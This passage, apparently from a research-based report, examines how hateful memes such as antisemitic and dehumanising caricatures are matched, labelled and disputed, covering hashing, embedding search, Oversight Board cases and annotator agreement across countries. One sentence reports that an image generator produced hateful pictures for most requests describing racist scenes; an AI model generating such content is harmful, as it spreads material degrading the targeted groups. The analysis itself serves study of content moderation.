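Zannettou and colleagues used these codes to track memes across 160 million images from 2.6 billion posts. The posts appeared between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board and Gab, a social network with many far-right users.

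They first grouped similar images from the 4chan board, Gab and The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump. They then compared the most representative image in each group with pictures from Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, which gave them names for 12,600 groups. Finally, they searched all four platforms for images within 8 bits of a group's representative image.

Their choice of 8 bits was a compromise, as their results for the 4chan images show:

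| Bits allowed to differ | Images placed in a group | Groups found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 21.5% | 34,146 |
| 6 | 27.0% | 37,292 |
| 8 | 37.2% | 38,851 |
| 10 | 72.2% | 30,737 |

At 10 bits, far more images were placed in a group, but many were placed in the wrong one. At 6 and 8 bits, fewer than 3% of the images in a sample of 200 groups were in the wrong group. The names were less accurate. Three of the researchers checked another 200 groups and judged 89% of the names correct.

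These figures measure wrong matches but not missed ones. Zannettou and colleagues think most of the ungrouped images were one-off pictures, such as photographs of strangers. They are probably right, but a caricature that somebody had redrawn only once would also be left ungrouped, and the researchers did not count how often this happened.

The Happy Merchant accounted for 124 groups on the 4chan board, more than any other subject except Donald Trump. It appeared in 49,608 posts there, or 3.8% of the posts that contained a named meme, and in 297 posts on Gab, or 1.1%. It was not among the twenty most common memes on Reddit or Twitter. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism*, which used a similar method, describes its counts of the caricature as a lower bound because the method labelled only groups that were unambiguously the Happy Merchant, and memes that merged it with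 other characters were harder to assess.

Zannettou and colleagues also estimated how memes spread between communities, using a statistical model in which each post temporarily raises the expected number of later posts, both in the same community and elsewhere. They estimated that every 100 memes posted on The_Donald led to about 46 posts in the other communities. For the 4chan board the figure was about 4, but it posted so many memes that its total influence was still large. These estimates cover all kinds of memes and are based on the timing of posts, because the researchers could not see where people had found the pictures.

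The method also needed little computing power. Two graphics processors compared 74 million Twitter images with the 12,600 groups in 12 days, or about 73 images a second. That speed is a large part of why hashing appeals to platforms.

Hashing was designed to ignore small changes, but a small change can reverse what a meme means. *A Web-Scale Analysis of the Community Origins of Image Memes* (2022) used hashing to merge versions of a meme that had different crops or captions. This makes sense for tracing where a template came from, but it would be a mistake in moderation, because a hateful meme could be grouped with a benign confounder that has the same picture and a new caption.

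### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can find versions of a caricature that look quite different from the original. A model such as CLIP computes an embedding for a known caricature, and the software then searches for images with similar embeddings. CLIP's embeddings reflect what a picture shows as well as how its light and dark areas are arranged, so a pencil sketch of the caricature can have an embedding close to the original's even when the two images' hashes have little in common.

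Yiting Qu and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to study how people make new versions of hateful memes, with the Happy Merchant caricature as their main example. They found regular relationships among the embeddings of images, and between those of images and text. Roughly speaking, adding the caricature's embedding to another image's gives a point close to the embeddings of pictures that combine the two.

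To see why this helps, suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for the caricature's features and one for a frog's. The original caricature would be (1, 0), a plain frog (0, 1) and their sum (1, 1). A frog with the caricature's nose and hands might be (0.9, 0.8). Its cosine similarity, the measure Mendelsohn and colleagues used for vermin, is 0.75 to the caricature alone but more than 0.99 to the sum, so a search that starts from the sum will find the hybrid more easily. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning.

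The same arithmetic works with words, so a moderator could combine the caricature with the name of a country or politician and search for versions about them. In images from 4chan, Qu and colleagues found about 3,300 variants of the Happy Merchant, some of them linked to particular countries, people or organisations. They propose using the method to flag new variants for human moderators to check. Human checking is sensible because a search by meaning can also return harmless pictures, such as other drawings of bearded men. It is also impossible to tell from the number of variants found how many the search missed.

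A detector can also use related memes as evidence. *Evolver* (2024) retrieves them, has a vision-language model describe what they have in common, and adds the description to the prompt. In one case, the model had missed that a meme mocked a boy's disability or genetic condition, but it corrected its answer when told that related memes discriminated against people with disabilities. The full system was 8.5% more accurate than the same model without help, but retrieving related memes accounted for at most 2.3% by itself. The method also risks flagging a harmless meme that reuses a hateful meme's picture, because the two memes are related.

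Image generators make searching by meaning more important, because a newly generated picture has no earlier copy and is unlikely to match anything in a collection of hashes. In Chu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to produce a picture more often than any other generator, but it still produced one for two thirds of the requests that described a racist scene in words, and all of those pictures were hateful.

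### The same drawing in a different place

Jensen argues that the Happy Merchant works "without context" because the drawing is so hostile that even a viewer who didn't realise the figure was meant to be Jewish could not reasonably see him as attractive or trustworthy. This is a convincing account of how the figure looks, but the drawing alone doesn't show why somebody posted it. Jensen's chapter reproduces the drawing with its antisemitic features marked in colour, and a matching system would treat that page the same way as a post on 4chan.

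Matching can also flag antisemitic pictures posted by museums that exhibit them, journalists who report on them and users who share them to condemn them. Better matching would not help, because the match is correct in all these cases. To tell these uses apart from propaganda, a platform needs the surrounding text and often some information about who is posting.

Matching also goes wrong when the picture should never have been in the collection. In September 2020, a Colombian Facebook user posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the country's police force. It showed three officers with raised batons who seemed to be kicking and beating someone. The cartoon was political criticism, not a racist caricature, but somebody had added it to one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks, which are collections of images that the company's systems can remove automatically wherever they appear.

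The user's case reached the Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 people had appealed against removals of the cartoon, and 98% of them had won. Each successful appeal reversed one removal, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank that caused them all until the Board took up the case.

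The 98% covers only appeals about this one cartoon, so it is not a general error rate for Meta's matching. The figure of 215 undercounts the people affected, since many users never appeal. As the case shows, a moderator who adds a harmless picture to a bank can cause the removal of every copy, whereas misjudging a single post normally removes only that post.

The Board overturned the removal and told Meta to quickly remove wrongly added images from its banks. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes the company's response, which included early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find the causes of false positives. A simple rule, such as suspending any entry after its first few successful appeals, could have caught this error much sooner.

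Outsiders have little chance of finding such errors. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, said in its comments on the case that Meta publishes little about its banks (CDT, 2022). Meta also takes part in a hash database that technology companies share to detect terrorist material, and CDT could not tell whether Meta's own banks included those hashes. An error in a shared database could cause wrongful removals on several platforms.

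### When people dispute the caricature itself

The Colombian cartoon clearly should not have been in the bank, but people disagree about whether other pictures belong there, such as those of Zwarte Piet, or "Black Pete". He is the helper of Sinterklaas, the Dutch Saint Nicholas, and people traditionally play him in blackface with big red lips and earrings. Many Dutch people know him from childhood as part of a children's festival, while others regard him as a racist caricature.

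In 2018, a Dutch court refused to make the organisers of a parade remove what campaigners called racist characteristics of Zwarte Piet, including the lips and earrings (DutchNews, *Anti Piet campaigners lose case to ban 'racist characteristics' from procession*, 2018). Less than two years later, Facebook banned blackface and antisemitic stereotypes as "implicit hate speech", which campaigners against Zwarte Piet welcomed (DutchNews, *Anti-Zwarte Piet campaigners welcome Facebook's ban on blackface*, 2020). Facebook therefore banned features that were still allowed in the parade, though the two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, because a court can refuse to order changes to a parade without approving of the costume.

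The Oversight Board considered the ban in 2021. Meta's *Case on depiction of Zwarte Piet* describes the post, a video of a child meeting three adults, one dressed as Sinterklaas and two as Zwarte Piet. Festive music plays, one of the Piets puts a hat on the child's head, and the Dutch caption describes the child as happy. The video is not a meme, and nothing in it seems intended to insult anyone. Facebook removed it under a rule against "dehumanizing comparisons", a category that includes blackface even though blackface does not compare people to animals or objects.

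A majority of the Oversight Board upheld the removal. They considered the caricature inseparable from negative and racist stereotypes. They cited documented discrimination and violence against Black people in the Netherlands linked to Zwarte Piet, and reports that Black children felt unsafe at home and were afraid to go to school during the festival. They were concerned that allowing posts like this video to accumulate would help create a degrading and discriminatory environment for Black people on Facebook, but they did not argue that this one video had caused the harms they cited.

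A minority saw too little evidence linking this video to the harm that removing it was meant to reduce. They also cited "Voice", Facebook's term for its commitment to free expression, which protects content that others find disagreeable. They considered blackface offensive but thought images of it were not always harmful.

The disagreement affects how a platform should use matching. If the harm comes from the accumulation of similar pictures, as the majority argued, there is a case for removing every version that a search finds, including a cheerful family video. On the minority's view, a platform would have to judge each post by its own likely effects and could use a search only to find posts to review. This disagreement cannot be settled with hashes or embeddings, because people have to decide what counts as a hateful caricature before they can use software to look for more of them. The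 Board's members could not agree on this for Zwarte Piet, even though they were considering the same video under the same rule.

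## How are memes labelled, and what does agreement show?

The Oversight Board could publish both a majority and a minority view of Zwarte Piet, but a detector's training data usually has one label for each meme. Researchers normally ask several annotators about the same meme and combine their answers. They also report how often the annotators agreed, but a high figure does not prove that the labels are right.

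### One meme's route into the dataset

If Facebook's annotators had rebuilt the cartoon of rats in a boat with a stock photograph of rats and kept the caption "the new neighbours are here", other annotators would have had to decide whether the meme was hateful before it could enter the Hateful Memes dataset.

Kiela and colleagues hired an annotation company rather than using a crowdsourcing platform, where almost anyone can sign up for small paid tasks. The annotators spent four hours learning to apply the hate speech definition. They then labelled memes in three pilot rounds and received feedback after each.

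In the real task, annotators rated a meme 1 if it was definitely hateful, 2 if they were not sure and 3 if it was definitely not hateful. An annotator who thought the rats stood for immigrants would give the invented meme a 1. Another might see a joke about a scruffy family moving in next door and give it a 3.

If the annotators mostly agreed, the majority decided the label. If they were badly split, for example with two ratings of 1 and three of 3, experts chose the label. If the experts disagreed too, Kiela and colleagues discarded the meme. An expert also checked every meme in the development and test sets, but not every meme in the training set, so mistakes that most annotators shared could remain there.

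Kiela and colleagues do not make clear how many people rated each meme. They write that three annotators did, and in the next sentence that they collected five annotations for every meme. Their example of a severe split has five votes, but they mention three annotators again in their analysis of agreement. The number matters most for disputed memes. If three people split two to one, two more votes could make the split four to one or reverse the result.

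### What happens to the disputed memes

Removing memes that experts cannot agree on gives cleaner labels, but it also makes the test easier than the real task, because a detector used on a platform still has to handle disputed memes. Suppose a platform has 100 memes, of which 80 are clear and 20 are disputed. If a detector classifies 72 of the clear memes and 11 of the disputed ones correctly, its accuracy is 83%. If researchers drop the disputed memes from the test, the same detector scores 90%.

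The human score of 84.7% accuracy on Hateful Memes has the same problem, because the annotators also worked on the filtered test set. They still disagreed with the official label on about 15% of the memes, so some memes left after filtering were not obvious.

Kiela and colleagues do not say how many memes they discarded for this reason. For the dataset of political memes in *IRON-Meme*, Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues (2026) kept a label only if at least two of their three annotators had chosen it, and 298 of 1,410 memes (21%) ended up without a consensus. Their questions were harder than "hateful or not", so the proportion discarded from Hateful Memes was probably smaller.

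Some dataset filters remove the kind of memes this subject is about. In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) report that they excluded every meme containing a cartoon from HarMeme, the collection of COVID-19 memes, because cartoons can be hard for AI systems to analyse. A detector's score on HarMeme therefore doesn't show how well it handles drawn caricatures or cartoon rats.

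Chu and colleagues also filtered the racist scenes in AnimalFarm strictly. They started with 792 images from 4chan and kept 35, all of which both annotators had accepted independently. Most of the others were presumably rejected for ordinary reasons, such as not being hateful. But a scene that only one annotator found hateful was also excluded, so the detectors that missed a quarter or more of AnimalFarm's images were missing versions of fairly clear cases.

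A dataset can also keep disputed memes and give them soft labels, which record the proportion of annotators who chose each answer.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of memes that two annotators label the same way. It can be high even if neither of them looks at the memes. If each annotator labels a random 90% of memes harmless and the rest hateful, both will choose "harmless" for about 81% of memes and "hateful" for about 1%, so they will agree on about 82%.

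An agreement coefficient removes the part that chance would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is how far the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives 1. The two people who labelled at random get about 0, because their observed agreement is no higher than the expected 82%.

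AnimalFarm shows how much difference this can make. Two annotators first labelled each of the 13,124 generated images, and a third decided the cases on which they differed. The published totals imply these first labels:

| First two annotators | Images |
|---|---:|
| Both chose "hateful" | 12,239 |
| One chose "hateful", the other "not hateful" | 521 |
| Both chose "not hateful" | 364 |

They agreed on 96.0% of the images, which sounds excellent. But 95.2% of all their labels were "hateful", so two people choosing labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 0.952² + 0.048² = 0.909 of the images. The coefficient is therefore:

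(0.960 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909) = 0.56

Chu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.562. The figure is low because annotators often disagreed about which images were harmless, and such images were rare. Of the 885 images that at least one annotator called harmless, both annotators called only 41% harmless.

The gap is even wider within the dataset. The annotators agreed on 98.2% of the images generated from written descriptions, but the published counts give an alpha of only about 0.06. They agreed on fewer of the images made by editing a picture, 92.6%, yet alpha is about 0.61. Almost all the images in the first group were hateful, and both annotators called just 5 of 7,956 harmless. With so few harmless images, it is hard to distinguish careful annotators from people who answer "hateful" every time. The low alpha is a reason to put less weight on the 98.2%, but it isn't evidence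 that the annotators were careless.

The annotators' disagreements are more informative than either number. Chu and colleagues found that annotators rarely disagreed about a noose or a slave market in the background, but did disagree about ambiguous details, such as a choice of colour or an animal's clothing. Seeing the human version of each scene first probably helped them to agree.

### Why the coefficients are hard to compare

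Researchers use several coefficients that share this formula but estimate chance differently. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and estimates chance from how often each one uses each label. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators and pools their labels. Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, and it works even when some annotators skip some memes. A kappa of 0.7 on one dataset and an alpha of 0.6 on another do not show which group of annotators agreed more. Even two values of the same coefficient are hard to compare if one dataset is half hateful and the other almost entirely hateful.

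For Hateful Memes, Kiela and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (written as 68.4). Annotators with that kappa would agree on 84% of memes if their answers were split evenly between yes and no. Kiela and colleagues call the kappa "moderate" and take it as a sign of how hard it is to decide what counts as hate speech.

Whether agreement is described as "moderate" or "substantial" depends on which published scale a researcher uses. Kiela and colleagues' 0.68 is "moderate", but the researchers who built an Arabic dataset described their 0.67 as "substantial", using the same coefficient and a more generous scale. The numbers are more useful than the adjectives, especially alongside the raw agreement and the share of memes with each label.

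### Do people agree less about finer questions?

That Arabic dataset allows a fairer comparison, because the same people answered several questions about the same memes. For *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), three native Arabic speakers labelled 5,000 memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter. They first decided whether a meme was hateful, then chose one or more types. To measure agreement on the types, the researchers treated each type as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged Cohen's kappa over all types and all pairs of annotators.

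| Question | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---:|
| Is the meme hateful? | 0.91 |
| What type of attack does the hateful meme contain? | 0.75 |
| What type of harmless meme is it? | 0.67 |

Agreement was lowest for the harmless memes, where annotators chose between humour, sarcasm and other. This is not surprising, since sarcastic memes are usually meant to be funny too.

Dehumanisation, whether explicit or implicit, was one of eight possible types of attack. The annotators found it in 347 of the 1,850 hateful memes (19%), so AHA-Memes is a promising dataset for studying it. But an agreement score averaged over all eight types cannot show how well they agreed on dehumanisation. It gives dehumanisation the same weight as exclusion, which they found in only 17 memes.

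Detectors were much worse than people at identifying the type of hateful meme. In Kmainasi and colleagues' tests, the best system, a fine-tuned vision-language model, had a macro F1 of 0.77 on whether a meme was hateful. No system scored above 0.34 on the type in the main comparison, partly because some types had so few examples. The researchers examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes and found that it had read the Arabic dialects correctly but had mistaken implicit attacks on religious groups or women for humour. The annotators agreed closely about whether memes were hateful, so disagreement among people is unlikely to be the main reason for these mistakes.

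Bollici and colleagues asked more interpretive questions. Their three annotators, all students aged 24, first named the social identities in a political meme, such as women, Democrats or climate activists. They then labelled each identity with a viewpoint (whether the meme took that group's side or targeted it) and one or more of nine narrative roles, including hero, victim, villain, fool and monster. The monster role covers portrayals of people as ugly or grotesque, so it overlaps with caricature.

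The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa and with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that two annotators share by the number that either of them used. If one annotator chooses "villain" and "fool" and another chooses only "villain", the index is 1/2. The Jaccard index does not correct for agreement by chance.

| Question | Jaccard index | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
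| Whose side is the meme on? | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Which social identities does it portray? | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| What role does each identity play? | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| All three together | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The two measures rank viewpoint and identity in opposite orders. Viewpoint has only two possible answers, so annotators will often agree by chance, and only kappa corrects for that. There were 38 possible identities, so chance agreement is much rarer. Narrative role ranks below both on either measure. Annotators chose roles separately for each identity, so some disagreements about roles may come from disagreements about who was in the meme.

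These labels also depend on the annotators' training. The official answers came from three students who had worked with the same detailed guidelines for three months. Five people without that training labelled 214 of the memes and had an average macro F1 of 49% against the official answers. Google's Gemini 3.6, whose prompts contained definitions from the same framework, reached 59%. This shows that Gemini's answers were closer to the students' answers, not that it understands political memes better than people do.

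HarMeme is an exception to the pattern. Pramanick and colleagues asked annotators whether a meme was harmless, partially harmful or very harmful, and Cohen's kappa was about 0.7. For harmful memes, they also asked whether the target was an individual, an organisation, a community or society at large. Kappa was higher for this question, at about 0.8, even though it had more possible answers. It is often easy to see that a meme attacks Donald Trump, but people can easily disagree about whether it is partially or very harmful. Agreement seems to depend less on the number of answers than on how much the annotators have to interpret.

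### Splitting "hateful" into tone and content

A more specific question can still be worth asking if the broad one mixes two things together. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Hate* that "hateful" mixes tone with content, because a meme can be rude without attacking a group, and can attack a group in polite language. They relabelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset for tone and content separately. A meme is uncivil if its tone is rude, disrespectful or dismissive, and intolerant if its content threatens democracy and pluralism, for example through prejudice, calls for segregation or degrading stereotypes.

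| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

Rudeness and intolerance usually occurred together, but about one meme in five had only one of them. The 6% that were intolerant but civil are the most worrying for a platform, because a detector that relies on swear words or insults would miss them.

Two experts and a trained non-expert labelled the memes. On tone, the experts agreed with each other 88% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. One expert agreed with the non-expert 71% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.39. The annotators discussed the guidelines and then relabelled the memes on which the experts differed. If the published figures were calculated after this relabelling, they overstate the experts' initial agreement. The final label was the majority's choice, so the non-expert's label could affect it only when the experts disagreed.

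The original "hateful" label mostly reflected the memes' content. It matched the new "intolerant" label for 89% of memes and the "uncivil" label for 80%. Kiela's annotators had labelled as hateful 92% of the memes containing racism, but only 35% of those containing political intolerance, such as calls to eliminate political opponents.

Herrmann and colleagues describe this focus on identity as an unstated choice. That seems unfair to Facebook's researchers, whose definition lists the protected characteristics and does not include political opinion. The finding is still a useful warning that training on these labels does little to teach a detector about political attacks. The original annotators had also labelled as hateful about 8% of the memes that the new annotators considered tolerant. Some of these mismatches may be mistakes in the original labels, and others may come from the different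 definition.

Herrmann and colleagues then trained two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, on the different labels.

| Model | Trained and tested on | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 36% | 9% |

Both models missed far fewer harmful memes with the new labels, but produced more false positives. However, the test labels changed along with the training labels, so the task was also different. Part of the improvement could have come from intolerance being easier to recognise.

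A fairer test kept the original "hateful" question and trained the models on the old and new labels together. Accuracy rose from 73% to 76% for LLaVA and from 77% to 82% for Qwen. Repeated training runs suggest that the gain is more dependable for LLaVA. Over five runs, its average accuracy on the validation set rose from 64% to 73%, with little variation between runs. Qwen's average rose only from 65% to 68%, and its results varied so much that the gain could easily be chance. More detailed labels probably help, but two models and a few hundred test memes are not enough to say by how much.

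### When everybody agrees on the wrong answer

Training can raise agreement between annotators. In HarMeme's trial round of 200 memes, Cohen's kappa for harmfulness was about 0.3, and it rose to about 0.7 after the annotators had learned the guidelines. The increase shows that they applied the guidelines more similarly, but annotators can also agree on a misreading.

The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) concerns a case in which this seems to have happened. In December 2021, a Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's cartoon "The Pied Piper". Though a video rather than a meme, it uses the same kind of comparison as the rats in the boat. The edit moves the story from Hamelin to Knin, a city in Croatia. Rats overrun the city and persecute its people because they want a "pure rat country". A piper from the village of Čavoglave then lures the rats into a tractor, and they disappear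 for ever.

The video never mentions Serbs, but according to the Oversight Board, its references make the target clear. Operation Storm, a Croatian military offensive, drove ethnic Serbs out of the area in 1995, and the tractor refers to their flight. Čavoglave is the home village of a singer whose band is known for an anti-Serb song. The rats' favourite song commemorates a Serbian Orthodox priest who led Serb forces in the Second World War. Comments under the post showed that viewers understood whom the video targeted.

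People viewed the video more than 380,000 times and reported it 397 times. About 40 moderators examined it and decided that it did not break Facebook's hate speech rule. They all spoke Croatian, according to the copy of the full decision in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, so unfamiliarity with the language cannot explain their decision. The Board inferred that they had read the rule as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. The video clearly showed rats, but nobody in it said whom they represented.

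If the video had been in a training dataset, its label would have looked reliable, because 40 trained, fluent annotators all agreed that it was harmless. A system that sends only disputed items to experts would not have sent them this video. A detector trained on such labels would learn to ignore implied targets, and if a better detector flagged the video, that would be counted as a false positive.

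The Board considered it reasonable to apply the rule to implicit references, given the rule's wording and purpose, but conceded, in a passage that CYRILLA reproduces, that the policy did not make this clear. The moderators may therefore have applied an unclear rule consistently, in which case the remedy would be to rewrite the rule. Facebook's definition for the Hateful Memes dataset covers "direct or indirect" attacks, which gives annotators a clearer reason to look for an unnamed target.

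Meta changed its mind twice about the video. When the Board took up the case in January 2022, the company decided that the video broke the spirit of the rule but not its letter, and removed it. Later, while preparing its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the video had also broken the letter of the rule and that all the earlier reviews had been mistaken.

The Board agreed that the video was hate speech, because it compared Serbs to rats and celebrated their expulsion. It also found that the video broke the rule against violence and incitement. Meta had interpreted the video as calling for expulsion without violence, but the Board thought that the reference to Operation Storm made the video a violent threat. The Board recommended telling moderators that the hate speech rule covers implicit references to a protected group if people would reasonably understand them.

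Meta accepted this only in part. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, Meta says its moderators must apply the letter of the policy consistently to a huge number of posts. It gives the example of a meme that pairs Adolf Hitler among German children with Angela Merkel among Syrian refugees, captioned "Germany then vs. Germany now". The meme could be an attack on refugees or a tribute to how much Germany has changed, and Meta leaves such posts up when it cannot tell.

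This concern is reasonable for ambiguous memes, but the Knin video was fairly clear to people who knew the history. Meta promised to remove implicit hate speech if someone escalates it to specialists and they can reasonably understand what the user meant. No one escalated the Knin video before it reached the Board, despite 397 reports and about 40 reviews.

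## Why do annotators disagree about the same meme?

Two people who apply the same rule can still disagree about what a meme means. One may read Meta's example of Hitler and Merkel as an attack on refugees, and the other as praise for modern Germany. People can also understand the content and still judge its harm differently, as the Oversight Board's members did when they disagreed about whether the Zwarte Piet video was harmful enough to remove.

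Background information can settle some disputes over a meme's meaning. An annotator may read the cartoon of rats on a boat as a joke about scruffy neighbours, then change the label on learning that the rats stand for immigrants. It is much less likely to settle disputes over judgement. Those need a more precise rule or a decision about whose view should count.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes three sources of disagreement: unclear instructions, items that are unclear without more context, and the annotators' own backgrounds and attitudes. Unclear items mainly cause disputes over meaning, while attitudes mainly cause disputes over judgement. Unclear instructions can cause either.

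### Telling the two kinds apart

Most datasets record only a final label, so they cannot show which kind of dispute lay behind it. A few projects asked more.

*Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (2026) had annotators interpret Chinese memes in two opposing ways, as harmless and as harmful. They read one meme, which contrasts life before and after graduation, as a self-deprecating joke about disappointed expectations. They then had to look for a harmful meaning in the same meme, as a critic with deep knowledge of the culture would. This shows that a meme can support two readings, but it doesn't show how many viewers would arrive at each.

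People with similar backgrounds often read a meme differently. Three students labelled political memes for Bollici and colleagues, and all three agreed on only 31% of them, even though they didn't have to judge whether the memes were hateful.

*Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports agreement on 3,984 English and Spanish memes, each labelled by six people. Fleiss' kappa was 0.28 for whether a meme was sexist and only about 0.19 for its intention, which includes whether it promotes sexism or portrays it to condemn it. Annotators who disagree about intention disagree about what the meme means, and this can decide how they label it.

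The clearest evidence of disputes over judgement comes from text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analysed HateXplain, a dataset of posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. Of the 950 disputed test posts, 405 (43%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" votes, so their annotators agreed that the posts were nasty but differed over whether they were bad enough, or of the right kind, to count as hate. Some of these annotators may also have disagreed about who the target was, which would be a dispute over meaning.

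A strict rule can prevent some of these disputes. Kmainasi and colleagues told annotators to label an Arabic meme "not hateful" if it was rude or insulting but had no protected target. That may be one reason their annotators agreed so closely about which memes were hateful. They still had to identify the target, but they did not have to decide how offensive a meme must be to count as hateful.

### The same memes in five countries

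To find out how much disagreement depends on where annotators live, researchers need people in different countries to label the same memes. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) took captions and pictures from an English-language meme-making site, machine-translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had native speakers correct the translations. They left out wordplay, which is hard to translate. The dataset has 300 memes, each in five languages with the same picture.

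The 445 annotators came from the USA, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Each was a native speaker who had spent most of their life in their country and did not identify with a second culture. All received the United Nations' definition of hate speech, with examples, in their own language. At least five people from each country labelled each meme, and the majority decided that country's label.

The share of memes labelled hateful ranged from 51% among American annotators to 63% among Chinese annotators. On average, the labels from any two countries matched 74% of the time. Agreement was highest between the USA and Germany (78%) and lowest between the USA and India (67%).

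All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes. On another 30%, one country differed from the other four, and on the remaining 26% the countries split three to two. Average agreement between pairs of countries can still be much higher than the rate of full agreement, because six of the ten pairs agree even when one country differs.

Agreement also depended on the subject:

| Subject | Memes | Average agreement between countries | Lowest agreement |
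|---|---:|---:|---|
| Religion | 61 | 78% | USA and India, 74% |
| Ethnicity | 81 | 77% | USA and India, 70% |
| Political issues | 44 | 75% | USA and China, 61% |
| Nationality | 95 | 69% | USA and India, 62% |
| LGBTQ+ | 19 | 61% | USA and China, 42% |

The figure for LGBTQ+ memes is unreliable because the category contains only 19 memes, all about transgender people and based on just three pictures. Annotators from the USA and China agreed on 8 of them. If they had agreed on three more, the figure would have risen from 42% to 58%.

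### Is the gap larger than ordinary noise?

Any two small groups of people will disagree about some memes, even if they come from the same town. Bui and colleagues estimated how much of this to expect as follows:

1. For each meme, they put the labels from all five countries together.
2. They drew two groups of five labels at random, ignoring nationality, and took the majority label of each group.
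3. They calculated how often the two groups agreed over all 300 memes.
4. They repeated the draw 30,000 times.

The random groups agreed on 79% of memes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The USA and India agreed on 67%, about six standard deviations lower, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Seven of the ten pairs of countries agreed significantly less often than the random groups did. The exceptions were Germany's pairings with the USA, Mexico and China.

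The same comparison shows that nationality explains only part of the disagreement. Random groups disagreed on about 21% of memes and pairs of countries on about 26%, so separating annotators by country added about five percentage points on average, and twelve for the USA and India. Comparing two groups from the same country would be a better baseline, but each meme had only about five labels per country, which was too few to split.

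The selection of memes also affects these figures. Two people first labelled each of 450 candidate memes, and Bui and colleagues then chose 300 for the main study so that those two had disagreed about 20% of them. The agreement rates therefore do not apply to memes in general.

Age could explain some of the disagreement between countries. Only 29% of the American annotators were in their twenties, compared with 60% to 74% in the other four countries. But age can't explain all of it, because the American and German groups differed in age and still agreed more than any other pair.

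### New Year in Cologne

Annotators in Germany judged a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" to be hateful, but those in the other four countries did not.

The caption contains no insult and names no group, but it may remind viewers of the mass assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve in 2015. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a fierce argument about Germany's refugee policy. A viewer who remembers this is likely to read the meme as an accusation against refugees. Someone who has never heard of the assaults may see a harmless remark about a party.

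The annotators seem to disagree about what the meme means, although Bui and colleagues did not ask them for their reasons. The researchers could test this by telling new annotators in the other countries about the assaults. If many then changed their labels, missing knowledge was the cause. Any who understood the reference and still considered the meme harmless would be disagreeing with the Germans about whether it is harmful.

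### What divided Americans and Indians

Bui and colleagues investigated why annotators in the USA and India disagreed. They recruited seven people who spoke Hindi and English, were born in one of the two countries and lived in the other, and felt they belonged to both cultures. The participants looked at memes that the two groups of annotators had labelled differently and explained in their own words why the labels might differ. The researchers sorted these explanations into six themes.

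Sensitivity about minorities and differing social norms together accounted for 53.6% of the explanations. One person said that Americans could see a meme as mocking an immigrant or a person of colour, but that brown people are not a marginalised group in India. Another said that a meme about a father disciplining his children is insulting to the father in India, where he is the patriarch, while American society expects parents to follow its rules on how to treat children.

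History, politics, and stereotypes that are unknown in one of the countries accounted for another 31%. For example, one meme relied on a stereotype about Asians that is familiar in the USA but, according to one of the seven, does not exist in India. Ambiguity accounted for 10.3%, including a meme about interviewers, who are not a protected group in either country. Translation errors accounted for 5.2%.

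When annotators do not know a stereotype, they miss what the meme implies and disagree with others about its meaning. Most of the examples about minorities and social norms look more like disagreements over judgement. Annotators agree that a meme makes fun of a brown man, for example, but disagree about whether he belongs to a group that needs protection. The themes do not correspond exactly to these two kinds of disagreement, and historical knowledge can affect either how annotators interpret a meme or how they judge it.

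These percentages are only a rough guide, because the seven people who produced them were explaining other people's votes. They also knew that annotators from the two countries had disagreed, which may have encouraged them to look for cultural reasons. The share for ambiguity seems too low. Annotators from the USA and India disagreed on 33% of the memes, and random groups disagreed on 21%, so much of the disagreement between the countries would probably have arisen between any two small groups.

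*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) came to a different result for English text. Of the 1,580 posts it examined, 692 received different labels in different countries. Ambiguity accounted for 44.3% of the reasons for the differences and subjectivity for 37.5%. The study used categories from earlier work on offensive language. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), that earlier work had found subjectivity to be the main cause. The shares depend on which items researchers choose and how they define the categories, so none of these figures is a general estimate.

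### Differences within a country

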